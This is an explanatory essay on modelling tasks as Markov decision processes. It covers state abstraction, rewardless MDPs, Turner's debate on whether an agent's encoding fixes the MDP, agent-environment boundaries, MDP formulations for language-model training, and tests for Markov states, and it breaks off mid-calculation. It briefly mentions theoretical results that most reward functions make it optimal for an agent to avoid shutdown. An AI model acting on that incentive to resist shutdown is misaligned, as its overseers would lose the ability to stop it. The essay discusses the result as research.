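# Modelling tasks as Markov decision processes with a fixed state abstraction, and the cost of leaving the reward out

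## What an MDP is, and the objection to using one for every task

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Cafiero (2026), in *Markov decision process*, course notes from the University of Vermont, lists operations research, recommendation systems and robotics among its uses. It is also the standard way to state a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from a numerical reward. The modeller has to decide what counts as a state, and two situations treated as the same state can't be distinguished later in the analysis. This raises the question of whether a single grouping of situations into states can serve every task. A related question is what theorists lose when they leave the reward out and reason about all or most reward functions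 at once.

An MDP has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a in state s, T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state, and R gives a number that measures how good the step was. The textbook section *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem* defines R on the state and the action, while *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it on states alone. Both are special cases of a Markov reward, which is a function of the current state, the action and the next state. For example, a delivery firm defines a Markov reward if it gives a reward of 1 for every step on which a van stands at a customer's door.

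Time in an MDP moves in discrete steps. The University of Washington's *MDP Model of Agency*, another set of course notes, adds that actions take effect instantaneously, so a run of events can be written as a list of alternating states and actions, called the history. The Markov assumption is that the current state and the chosen action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the modeller describes the situation. In chess, the positions of the pieces are not enough, because a king that has moved and come back can no longer castle. Including castling rights in the state fixes this particular problem.

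A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history in any way, as in the Washington notes, but the simplest kind always takes the same action in a given state, such as braking at a red light. In a finite MDP with a Markov reward, some policy of this kind is always optimal, so an agent with a Markov state can forget the past without loss. This is the main practical reason for wanting a Markov state.

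To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and that number is the discounted value. Starting from state s and following policy π, it is

V(π, s) = E[ R(s₀) + γ R(s₁) + γ² R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

where E stands for the average over chance and reward attaches to states. A reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds γ³ to the sum, or 0.729 if γ is 0.9. With γ near 0 the agent cares about little beyond the present, and with γ near 1 it weighs the distant future almost as heavily as the next step.

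Turner and colleagues write the same quantity using two vectors, f and r, each with one entry per state. Each entry in f is the expected number of visits that a policy will make to that state, with a visit t steps ahead counted as γᵗ. For example, an agent that stays in one state for ever makes 1/(1−γ) discounted visits to it, which is ten when γ is 0.9. Each entry in r is the state's reward. The value of the policy is the dot product of f and r. The vector f depends on the transitions, the policy and the discount factor, while r depends only on what somebody wants. One can therefore work out every f that an environment permits before anyone has chosen an r.

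An agent need not start out knowing everything the MDP contains. In *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent initially knows the possible states and actions, but not the transition probabilities or the reward function. At each step it observes the state of the world and the reward it has just received. Seeing the whole state and seeing the reward are both idealisations.

### A robot with a parcel

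For example, a robot carries a parcel between a dock and a bay. On every step it moves from one to the other, and its only choice is how to drive. "Slow" leaves the parcel as it is. "Fast" breaks an intact parcel with probability 0.5. A broken parcel stays broken. The robot has a camera that shows only the robot's position.

The situation at any moment consists of a position and a condition of the parcel, which makes four environment states. An environment state is a full description of the situation, whether or not the agent can perceive it. The transitions are these, with probability 1 wherever the table gives no number:

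| Environment state | After "slow" | After "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Dock, intact | Bay, intact | Bay, intact (0.5) or bay, broken (0.5) |
| Dock, broken | Bay, broken | Bay, broken |
| Bay, intact | Dock, intact | Dock, intact (0.5) or dock, broken (0.5) |
| Bay, broken | Dock, broken | Dock, broken |

An observation is what the sensors deliver at one step, and here the only two are "dock" and "bay". A robot at the bay receives the same image whether its parcel is intact or smashed.

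A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, separates environment states from observations. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and, for each environment state, the probability of each observation. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on formal models of agents, describes the order of events in a POMDP: the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state at random according to the transition probabilities, and the agent then receives an observation whose probability depends on that new state. For the parcel robot, the observation probabilities are all 0 or 1 because the camera always distinguishes the dock from the bay. The environment is still Markov in its four states, but the agent doesn't have access to them.

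Under partial observation, the agent does not see the states themselves, so its history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. That sequence can hold more information than the latest observation. For example, a robot whose history is "dock, fast, bay" has reason to doubt that its parcel is intact, even though it would have received the same image after driving slowly.

The remaining source of lost detail is the modeller. A state abstraction is a function that maps states to a smaller number of abstract states and treats those mapped together as the same. A road map, for example, reduces every address in a town to one dot. In the parcel example, a modeller who ignored the parcel would map the four environment states to two, giving the same division that the camera imposes. The modeller chooses this division, whereas the camera's hardware determines it, but the difference doesn't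 affect the reasoning that follows.

A model-irrelevant abstraction merges two states only if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probabilities of moving to each abstract state. Planning on the abstract states then gives the right answer for the original problem. For example, if the colour of the warehouse walls affects neither the robot's reward nor its movements, states that differ only in whether the walls are green or grey can be merged. Because the definition includes the reward, whether an abstraction qualifies depends on the reward function. If the warehouse stays the same but the owner starts rewarding the robot for reporting the wall colour, those states can no longer be merged.

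There are good reasons to abstract despite that risk. *On The Necessity of Abstraction* (Konidaris, 2018) describes a dilemma for any generally intelligent agent. The agent needs rich sensors and a rich set of movements to handle a wide range of problems, but many single tasks become feasible only under a formulation made for that problem. Konidaris concludes that such an agent must be able to form abstract representations specific to the task. The project page *markov state abstractions* gives the example of a household robot that needs a camera sharp enough to see which way light switches are set, but may also have to fold laundry, drive a car or play chess. The page also warns that pretending a representation is Markov when it is not can lead to worse decisions.

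A rewardless MDP is an MDP without its reward function, so it has only states, actions and transitions. Some papers write it MDP\R or call it a controlled Markov process. The table of the robot's transitions is already one, since nothing in it records what anybody wants. One firm might pay for an intact parcel and another for time spent at the bay, and both could use the same table. Turner and colleagues define the rewardless MDP with finite sets of states and actions, and they also let the discount factor vary. They leave out the reward because somebody may know the environment a system will enter without knowing the exact reward that will train it, or may want to reason about future agents whose details nobody has settled. They then prove generic results, such as that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

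### The deleted objection

Generic results of that kind are only as good as the states they rest on, and several people told Alex Turner, the paper's first author, that the choice of states was subjective. Turner (2021) answered in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that the agent's encodings of states and actions, together with the dynamics of the task, determine which MDP is right. In a short, ill-tempered exchange in the comments, someone attacked the approach on different grounds. The objector later deleted their comments, so the thread now shows four deletion marks around three replies by Turner, and the only surviving parts of the objector's text are the lines Turner quoted.

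The objector makes four claims in those lines. First, a state abstraction ought to be model-irrelevant. The surviving words are "say we agree", so the objector offered this as a shared premise, and any argument for it is lost. Second, it is already doubtful that one specific state abstraction can model all tasks. Third, a result about fragility or impossibility should follow when the reward reaches the agent in a way "decoupled from the agent's sensors", which the objector took to be the prominent case in practice. Fourth, one may still work with a rewardless MDP, but generic theoretical analysis of it will therefore be of severely limited use.

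The objector hedged the claim about fragility, saying only that they suspected the argument generalised. Turner mentions having read a formal version, so the objector must also have posted one at some point. That version is lost along with the rest, so nobody can now check whether it proved anything.

The objector does not explain in the fragments how the four claims fit together, so what follows is a reconstruction, and the objector may have meant something else. Model-irrelevance depends on the reward, so an abstraction that suits one task can fail for the next, and a theorist who leaves the reward open has no single reward function against which to test the abstraction. Sensors add to the problem because they merge situations before the modeller can choose how to separate them. If a firm rewards the parcel robot for keeping its parcel whole, no reward function on the two states "dock"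 and "bay" can express that reward. A theorem about most reward functions on those two states would still be true, but it would not apply to the firm's reward.

Even after this reconstruction, the claim about decoupling can be read in two ways. "Decoupled" might mean that the reward arrives through a separate channel from the camera and other sensors. This is the textbook arrangement in reinforcement learning, where the learner receives a state and a reward. On this reading the objector was right to call the case prominent, but it is hard to see what is impossible about it, since a robot that notices its reward has stopped can infer that the parcel is broken. "Decoupled" might instead mean that the reward depends on something that the agent's observations do not determine and that no other signal reveals while it acts. That would clearly be a difficulty, but the surviving lines give no count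 of cases and no example to support the claim that most practical cases are like this.

### What Turner replied

Turner began by questioning why an abstraction should have to be model-irrelevant. He argued that the rewardless MDP is complete once somebody gives the agent sensors and actions, so no theorist picks an abstraction afterwards and the condition has nothing to apply to. This reply deals well with the half of the condition about transitions, provided that what the agent receives predicts what it will receive next. It does not address the half about equal rewards, because fixing the sensors and actions does not fix the reward.

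Turner replied to the doubt that one abstraction can serve all tasks by saying he had never claimed it could, if "tasks" meant different deployments of an agent. He starts with the underlying environment, which he assumes to be Markov, and considers the various ways people might encode states and actions for the agent. For each encoding, he fixes a distribution over reward functions, which represents the goals one expects the agent to have, and then sees what the theory predicts. The encoding may differ between deployments, and so may the prediction. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference to the prediction in practice, but he explicitly did not claim this.

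He did not understand the suggestion about decoupled rewards and asked for a concrete example. After reading the formal version, he still could not connect it with his post. He guessed that the worry might be that people usually write reward functions in terms of selected features, or use different abstractions for different objectives, and that nobody knows how this interacts with the theorems. He wrote that he had been thinking about that too, but that the post did not cover it. He then asked for a plain-English description of a situation where the objection holds, without the word "model".

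The word "model" had caused some confusion. Turner used it for the dynamics of the environment, which can be drawn as a graph of states and arrows. He added a note that he did not mean an agent's internal picture of the world, and that he should have picked a better term. He also held that anyone who says an MDP has a different model must either dispute the actual dynamics or claim that somebody will physically supply the agent with a different encoding. The objector insisted on a third alternative. Turner replied that he did not know what it was, and it does not appear in the surviving text. If the reconstruction above is right, the third alternative may have been that the dynamics and the encoding stay as they are, but the reward requires a finer division of states than the encoding provides.

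Turner granted something close to that in an exchange with another commenter in the thread. He accepted the fact that the reconstructed objection relies on, writing that the representations of states and actions determine which reward functions one can express, and he thought it right for the theory to reflect this. The remaining disagreement is over whether the rewards that the encoding cannot express are rare enough, or far enough from the theory's purpose, to set aside.

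The exchange ended with both sides inclined to stop and Turner offering a call. What remains of the exchange contains no concrete case. The parcel robot could be one, if its owner cares about the parcel and nothing the robot receives reveals the damage. A defender of Turner's position could answer that this robot has the wrong camera, and that a robot with a better one is a different deployment with a different MDP.

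## Fixing what the agent receives and what it can do

If a better camera gives the parcel robot a different MDP, a modeller has to decide what the robot receives before listing any states. The interface is the chosen encoding of what the agent receives and of the actions it can take. For the robot, it consists of the two camera images and the two ways of driving. Choosing an interface also separates the agent from the environment, because everything beyond the interface counts as environment. The robot's motors are therefore part of the environment, even though they sit on the same chassis as the software.

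### Pac-Man and the 5 googolplex states

In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner uses Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player round a maze, to argue that this choice settles everything else. He keeps the game's rules but drops its score. The player has a red ghost to the left and open maze to the right. A player who loses the last life stays for ever in a "game over" state that shows the final configuration. When the discount factor is near 1, most reward functions make it optimal to go right, since a player who goes left gets stuck in one "game over" state and collects only its reward from then on.

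The commenter ofer had objected to an earlier example of this kind. Ofer wrote that one could just as well imagine that a single end state is really a million states that look alike to us. An agent heading that way would have a million endings to choose from, so most reward functions would favour going there. Turner raised the number to 5 googolplex for Pac-Man (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and admitted that he used to accept the objection.

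His answer starts from the fact that a trained policy is a function. Its input encodes the situation, for example as a game screen, and its output gives a probability for each action. The actions might be ten numbers that can be sent to the computer running the game. If the inputs satisfy the Markov assumption, they are the states, the outputs are choices among the actions, and the game's real behaviour determines the transition probabilities, so a theorist has nothing left to choose.

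Anyone who says that the red ghost is really 5 googolplex states is therefore claiming that the encoding gives the policy a different input for each variant, and that a reward function could in theory reward one variant and not another. Turner grants that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost. But it is false, because the arcade screen can't show that many images. It has 224 by 288 pixels, so even if every pixel could take any of 256 colours, there would be fewer than 10¹⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible images, far less than a googolplex.

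Turner leaves out hardware faults and stray gamma rays, which he thinks are not worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy. He also expects the argument to hold for POMDPs.

### Shimi's reply

Adam Shimi replied under the post that he agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasons. He accepted that the real world more or less fixes the MDP once somebody has chosen the interface, but said that the choice of interface is then the subjective decision.

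His example was a Pac-Man with three states: the starting position, the red ghost, and "live happily ever after", which stands for everything that can follow from going right. Left and right now lead to one state each, so going right no longer keeps more options open. A program with only these three inputs would play badly, because its input would be the same wherever the ghosts were. The three states might not even form a valid MDP, because if a ghost can still catch the player later on, the chance of dying at the next step depends on positions that "live happily ever after" doesn't record.

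Shimi did not recommend this encoding, and thought a trade-off would rule it out. Modellers want few enough states and actions to keep the model simple and legible, but enough for the agent to respond to subtle differences and perform well. His three-state game is too coarse for good performance, and ofer's million look-alikes make the model too complex. Shimi doubted that any single encoding strikes a perfect balance. He expected the acceptable ones to be mostly similar, and thought the same actions would probably keep options open in all of them.

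Turner answered that the interface depends on the agent architecture people use, which is an empirical question. When Shimi asked whether he thought each problem has only one right encoding, Turner said no. He meant only that a given architecture fixes the states and actions, not that there is "One Architecture To Rule Them All". One makes separate predictions for each encoding, as he also told the commenter whose comments were deleted.

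Shimi also worried about how to test a claim about the encoding. If refuting the claim about 5 googolplex states meant finding optimal policies and watching them, researchers might have to run the dangerous agents they hoped to avoid building. Turner replied that they don't have to run anything, because they can work out the graph from the dynamics and the two encodings.

Turner is right that the number of states in an existing system is a matter of fact, which answers the objection about look-alike states. Shimi is right, as Turner concedes, that the task does not select the system. This matters little when the agent already exists, since one can read its code, but it matters more when a forecaster wants to know about agents that nobody has built. Suppose the forecaster gives probability 0.9 to an encoding under which 80% of reward functions favour going right, and 0.1 to an encoding under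 which 50% do. The overall figure is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.77. Turner is right that such a prediction has no subjective degrees of freedom once one accounts for beliefs about the architecture and the rewards that go with it, but the 0.9 is still somebody's judgement. Neither Turner nor Shimi offered evidence for the hope that sensible encodings agree.

### Moving the line changes the values

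*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the mathematics depends on where one draws the line between agent and environment. In a common set-up for Atari video games, a program receives the screen at full resolution, shrinks the image, and passes the small version to a neural network. The states are full screens if the shrinking counts as part of the agent, and small images if it counts as part of the environment. The program runs identically either way, but Q*, the best expected discounted reward that can follow each state and action, changes. This is because two full screens with different values may shrink to the same small image.

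Jiang's smallest example lasts a single step. The agent meets situation A or B with equal probability and has one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has only one candidate reward function, which predicts 0.5 in both situations. If we instead treat the learner's inability to distinguish A from B as part of the environment, there is only one situation, its action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the prediction of 0.5 is exactly right. The learner can't tell these two problems apart.

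A standard kind of guarantee for such a learner has the form

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′)).

Here v is the expected reward of the learner's policy, and v* is the best expected reward, which is 0.5. C measures how thinly the data cover the available actions, and is 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error from finite data, which Jiang sets to 0. ε′ is the average squared gap between the true reward function and the nearest candidate. With one situation, ε′ is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. With two situations, ε′ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the guarantee drops to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. That guarantee is worthless because no reward in the problem is below 0, yet the learner earns 0.5 on average in both versions.

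With a single action the learner cannot lose anything, and Jiang offers the example only to show that the standard analysis is inconsistent. Jiang also builds an alternative analysis whose assumptions and guarantees stay the same wherever one draws the line between agent and environment, but does not ask theorists to give up the standard one, which is easier to work with.

Moving the boundary between the agent and its environment doesn't change the expected reward of a given policy from the starting situation, because one can estimate that reward by running the policy many times and averaging. But it can change the optimal policy and its value. Generic results are about optimal policies, so anyone who states one has to specify where the boundary is.

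Jiang considers the extreme case, which he calls "boundary 0". If the state includes the whole memory of the computer running a simulation, it includes the pseudorandom number generator, and every transition becomes certain. Suppose a firm simulates the parcel robot and rewards it for an intact parcel, with a small bonus for driving fast. An expert with access to the generator drives fast exactly when the next number will leave the parcel intact, so it never breaks one. A learner that receives only the position and the parcel's condition sees the expert drive fast about half the time, for no visible reason. If it copies that frequency, the parcel survives each step with probability 0.75 and ten steps with probability about 0.06. Jiang proves that an optimal expert's demonstrations can even be completely useless to a learner that receives less information. This mismatch can arise in practice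 when researchers train a network on screen images to imitate a planner that restores the simulator's full memory.

Jiang's examples also raise some difficulty for Turner, because the Atari program has one architecture, yet the boundary between agent and environment can go before or after the shrinking step. Turner's wording implies the convention that the states are whatever the policy function takes as input. This helps, but one could also treat a neural network's early layers as preprocessing.

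*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) offers an explanation of why theorists so often leave the line between agent and environment unexamined. It argues that the field concentrates on environments. Researchers can easily name a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP or one of its variants, but they have no standard model of an agent. Q-learning, a popular algorithm that estimates Q*, is only one example of an agent. This is a position paper, and it doesn't test the explanation empirically. The explanation does fit the Atari case, where nobody had needed to say which parts of the program made up the agent.

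Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take the argument further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that a system can be called an agent only relative to some arbitrary commitments, one of which is where its boundary lies. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick that a person is holding may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They claim that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

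"Arbitrary" seems too strong a word for the boundary when someone is modelling a particular machine. An engineer who wants to know what a network can learn has a good reason to draw it at the network's input, since differences that never reach the input cannot affect the output. The paper leaves open how to choose a boundary, and suggests predictive or explanatory usefulness as one possible principle. Shimi's trade-off is a similar principle.

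### Three formulations for one language model

The same choice comes up in current work on language models. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text, a program or a person scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Researchers describe this process in at least three ways, even for the same network.

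| | Per token | Per turn | Acting on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | All earlier turns and the latest input | The machine's files, programs and open pages, often with the text so far |
| Action | One token | One whole response | One whole command, tool call or message |
| Transition | Append the token | Append the response, then whatever comes back | The machine changes and returns a partial view of the result |
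| Where chance enters | The model's choice of token | The model's choice and the reply | The model's choice and, usually, the machine |

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the per-token version, in which the next state is the current text with the new token appended, so transitions are deterministic and all the randomness is in the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) models the same process as an MDP without a reward, and adds that a text containing the end-of-sequence token never changes again. This suits Turner's argument well, because anyone who knows the encodings can write down the whole transition function without measuring anything.

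One can also treat a whole response as a single action, and *CPGD* (2025) defines this response-level version alongside the per-token one. If the model writes only one response, the episode ends after one step. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the per-token version also effectively reduces to a one-step problem, partly because each state already contains every action that led to it. This is plausible for a model that answers unaided, but much less so for one that runs a web search halfway through, because the best continuation depends on results that aren't available at the start.

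The per-turn version is meant for such cases. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the full interaction so far plus the current query, and the action as the whole response. It objects to treating each token as a step because of the effect on the critic, a second network that learns to estimate the value of each state. Steps within a response add one token each, but the step between responses adds a whole block of text from outside. According to the paper, the critic tends towards an average over these two kinds of step and so estimates both badly.

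They tested the idea on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They report that their per-turn method outperformed the per-token one. Both methods do the same computation inside the network and differ in where training measures value and applies updates, so the comparison tests the formulation fairly directly, but only on small models and two text-only environments.

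The result makes it harder to say that the architecture alone determines the MDP. The network produces tokens one at a time, which favours the per-token version. But *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the environment executes a command only when it is complete, which favours the per-turn version. *Agent-R1* (2025) also uses the round of interaction as its unit, and *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole tool call.

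The unit also changes the effect of the discount factor, γ. Suppose success comes after three turns of 100 tokens each, and γ is 0.99. Discounting once per turn multiplies the reward by 0.99³, or about 0.97. Discounting once per token multiplies it by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, which gives the agent a strong incentive to be brief. Setting γ to 1 removes this difference, but the agent then has no reason to prefer the shorter of two correct answers.

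When a model acts on a computer, the text it sees is only part of the situation. An agent that saves a file and reads "done" has the same text in front of it whether or not another program has since overwritten the file. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts the POMDP that an acting agent faces with the one-step problem of training on human preferences. Researchers disagree about how to model the computer. The *Practitioner's Guide* assumes that its transitions are deterministic, which suits a text game. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which actions earned a reward, treats them as random because tools and web pages can respond differently each time, which suits a live website.

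Zhang's survey also shows the problems that arise when a modeller mistakes the text for the state of the machine. Feeding an old text back into a model does not restore the exact internal state from which it was generating, and neither doing this nor restoring that internal state brings back the files on the computer. As in Jiang's point about simulators, what counts as returning to a state depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment.

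Zhang gives a small proof that this can matter. A hidden switch is on or off with equal probability, and the agent's text is always the same. For some reason the agent always takes action 1 when the switch is on and action 0 when it is off, and every run succeeds. Either of two cases could be true. In the first, action 1 works in either position and action 0 works only when the switch is off, so action 1 is better by one half on average. In the second, action 0 works in either position and action 1 works only when the switch is on, so action 1 is worse by one half on average. The logs of text, actions and rewards are identical in both cases.

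### Why a state made of all the text gives a tree

Suppose the model has only two tokens, a and b. One step after the prompt there are two possible states, after two steps there are four (aa, ab, ba and bb), and after three there are eight. Each state after the prompt can only have come from the same text without its last token, so the state graph is a tree, except that finished texts loop back to themselves. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the tree has 2.5 billion branches after two steps.

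The per-turn graph is a tree for the same reason, although it also branches wherever the environment could send different replies. The parcel robot's graph is not a tree, since the robot keeps returning to the dock. The graph of a computer's own states is not a tree either, because an agent can create a file, delete it, and leave the disk as it was. *AgentRL* (2025) defines a composite state from the environment's state and the text so far. Including the text makes the graph a tree, because the text still shows that the agent created and deleted the file.

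The software can undo this when it shortens long texts. If it drops old tokens from the model's input, two different histories can produce the same input. The same can happen if it replaces earlier turns with a summary. *Agent-R1* explicitly allows a context that transforms the earlier history instead of preserving it.

In the comments under Turner's post, ofer described a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, and asked whether that includes messages sent after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, no conversation ends early, and every state in the tree of possible conversations has the same number of branches. Turner agreed that most reward functions then favour no particular kind of action, which matters for generic results. He added that the branching would become uneven if somebody could shut the chatbot down for saying strange things, and that resources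 in the outside world have no effect in a model whose states and transitions omit them. Evidence about the text-only MDP is therefore no reassurance about the same network when it controls a computer.

### Checks before going on

Before asking whether the observations are Markov, a modeller should check the following:

- Trace the data to the function that training will adjust, and write down its input after all cropping, shrinking, truncation and summarising. The specification of the camera isn't enough if the software discards half the image.
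- For any two situations listed as separate states, find the difference in that input. If there is none, they may be different environment states, but the agent does not receive them as different.
- Write down when an action takes effect. If the environment waits for a complete command, decide whether a step is a token or a command, and choose the discount factor to match.
- List everything that can cut the interaction short, such as a shutdown, a time limit or a customer who leaves, and include it in the transitions.
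- If the method involves going back to an earlier state, say what it restores: the text, the network's internal state, the machine, or all of them.
- Move the line to one other defensible place and work out the result again. If the conclusion changes, state the boundary along with the conclusion.

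## Making the observations into a Markov state

Fixing the interface determines what the agent receives, but one observation may not be enough to predict the next. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, notes that every process formally becomes an MDP if one takes the whole history as the state. The state then contains everything earlier that the next step could depend on.

Using the whole history as the state makes the number of states grow exponentially. With two observations and two actions, each step has four possible outcomes, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty. The parcel robot has fewer, because its camera image always alternates between dock and bay and only its driving varies, but there are still 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories after ten steps from a known start.

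Using the full history as the state also means that the agent never visits the same state twice in a run, since each history is longer than the one before. Learning algorithms for MDPs average over repeated visits, so they have nothing to average in a single unbroken run, and theorems that assume repeated visits don't apply. They can apply if somebody keeps restarting the task, since short histories then recur from one run to the next. Planning is harder too. Most planning methods solve the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. In a small MDP the same few values appear on both sides, so one can solve for them. Hutter points out that with histories, the right-hand side always refers to a longer history than the left.

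### Four ways to a smaller state

What the modeller wants is a summary of the history that predicts as well as the whole history does. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, define a summary z as Markov if

Pr(z′, r | z, a) = Pr(z′, r | z, a, all earlier summaries and actions),

where a is the action, r the reward and z′ the next summary. The reward matters in this definition. For the parcel robot without a reward, the camera image is already Markov, because it only alternates. It stops being Markov when somebody adds a reward that depends on the parcel.

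The simplest summary is a window of the last k observations, with the actions taken between them. Hutter gives classical physics as an approximate example for k = 2, since you can work out a ball's velocity from two successive positions but not from one. With two possible observations and two possible actions, a window of four observations has 2⁴ × 2³ = 128 possible values, and this number doesn't grow with time.

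A window fails when something important happened before it began. In Cameron Allen's example, a robot can move between a bedroom and a hallway, flip the bedroom light's switch from the hallway, or go to sleep in the bedroom. Sleeping earns 1 if the light is off and −1 if it is on. The environment has four states, but suppose the robot's camera is too coarse to show the switch, so the hallway always looks the same. If the robot leaves a lit bedroom and flips the switch N times, it needs N + 1 steps of history to predict whether the bedroom is still lit. No fixed window of k steps is therefore long enough, because the robot can flip the switch k times.

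Treating the hallway as a single state and using an average, such as a probability of 0.5 that the bedroom is lit, still doesn't make the state Markov, because earlier steps can change the prediction. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar four-state example, in which one transition has probability 0.5 given only the current abstract state, but probability 1 given one earlier step as well. The average also depends on how the agent behaves. If the robot learns to always flip the switch exactly once on leaving a lit bedroom, it will find the bedroom dark every time it returns, and the 0.5 will be wrong.

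The example is easy to handle with a belief state, a probability distribution over environment states that the agent updates after every action and observation. A robot that has just left a lit bedroom gives probability 1 to the light being on, and each flip changes this to 0 or back to 1. For the parcel robot, driving slowly leaves the probability of an intact parcel unchanged, and driving fast halves it. Three fast steps from an intact start give 1/8, and the order of fast and slow steps no longer matters. The belief state of a POMDP is always Markov, but computing it requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learner usually lacks. Allen and colleagues (2024) remark that the designer then has to know details of the problem the agent is meant to help with. There can also be infinitely many belief states even when there are few environment states, as the parcel robot's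 repeated halving shows.

A predictive state representation consists of the probabilities of certain future observations, given certain future actions, so it doesn't need to name hidden states. In the hallway, the probability of seeing a lit bedroom after moving there now would be enough on its own. Flipping the switch changes this probability from p to 1 − p. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Majeed, 2021), includes such representations in its catalogue of abstractions, alongside belief-based models.

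Alternatively, the agent can learn what to remember. A memory function takes the latest observation, the latest action and the current memory, and returns a new memory. The sleepy robot needs only one bit, which it sets on leaving the bedroom and reverses on each flip. In practice, researchers usually train a recurrent neural network, which passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, and let reward determine what it keeps. This approach needs no model of the environment, but nothing guarantees that the resulting memory is Markov.

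### Testing a candidate state on recorded data

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a statistical test that needs only logs of states and actions. If the state is Markov, the past should not help to predict the future once the present is known. One model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the previous state and action from the current ones. The test averages the product of the two models' errors, which should be near zero if the state is Markov. The expected product is zero as long as one of the models is exactly right, so moderate errors in both do less damage than they would in a test with one model.

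The test predicts exp(iμ·S), where S is the next state, i is the square root of −1 and μ is a list of random weights, because predicting only the average next state could miss a change in its spread. The expected values of this expression for all possible μ together determine the whole distribution of S. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random sets of weights for the future and the past, and allowed gaps of up to eight further steps between the two. They took the largest scaled average as the test statistic and used simulation to find how large it would be by chance.

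To choose a window, they run the test with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first k that the test does not reject. They tried this on eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, divided into hours. The state contained blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the amount of insulin. For each window, they also learned an insulin policy from three of the patients and estimated its value on the other three, averaging over all 20 ways to divide the six.

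| Hours in the window | p-value | Estimated value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −90.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −57.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | −63.8 |
| 4 | 0.068 | −52.6 |
| 5 | – | −56.2 |
| 6 | – | −60.1 |
| 7 | – | −63.7 |
| 8 | – | −54.9 |
| 9 | – | −65.1 |
| 10 | – | −59.6 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the state is Markov. Shi and colleagues rejected any window with a p-value below 0.01, so they stopped at four hours, which also had the best estimated value. Both measures give strong evidence against a one-hour state, but the evidence for exactly four hours is much weaker. Eight hours did almost as well, and the gap between four and eight is smaller than many of the gaps between neighbouring windows. A p-value of 0.068 means only that the test failed to find a violation in six patients' data. The proof also assumes that the recorded actions depended only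 on the current state, which is doubtful because patients can remember what they ate three hours ago.

The test worked as intended when Shi and colleagues ran it on simulated patients whose glucose depended on the last four hours. It rejected windows of four or more hours about as often as its chosen error rate allowed, and it got better at rejecting shorter windows as the number of patients grew.

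They also tried the Tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and each noise points to the correct door with probability 0.7. No finite window is Markov here, because every earlier noise adds evidence about where the tiger is. With an allowed error rate of 0.1, the test rejected windows of up to ten observations well over half the time in almost all settings, though less often for the longer windows. When the researchers added the tiger's true position to the state, the rate of false rejections stayed close to the allowed rate. If the test rejects every window up to a chosen maximum, their procedure classifies the problem as a POMDP.

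### The lambda discrepancy

Allen and colleagues (2024) detect when memory is needed by estimating the same value in two ways. A Monte Carlo estimate averages the discounted rewards that followed an observation. A one-step temporal-difference estimate adds the reward just received to γ times the current estimate for the next observation. The one-step estimate assumes that the observations are Markov, meaning that the next observation contains everything relevant to the future. A parameter λ interpolates between the two methods, with λ = 0 giving the one-step estimate and λ = 1 giving Monte Carlo. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the value estimates at two settings of λ.

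The parcel robot gives a case small enough to work out by hand. Suppose its owner pays 1 for each step that begins with an intact parcel, γ is 0.9, and the robot always drives fast. Its position makes no difference to the reward, so we can ignore it and treat every observation as the same. The parcel survives each step with probability 0.5, so the expected discounted number of intact steps is

1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82,

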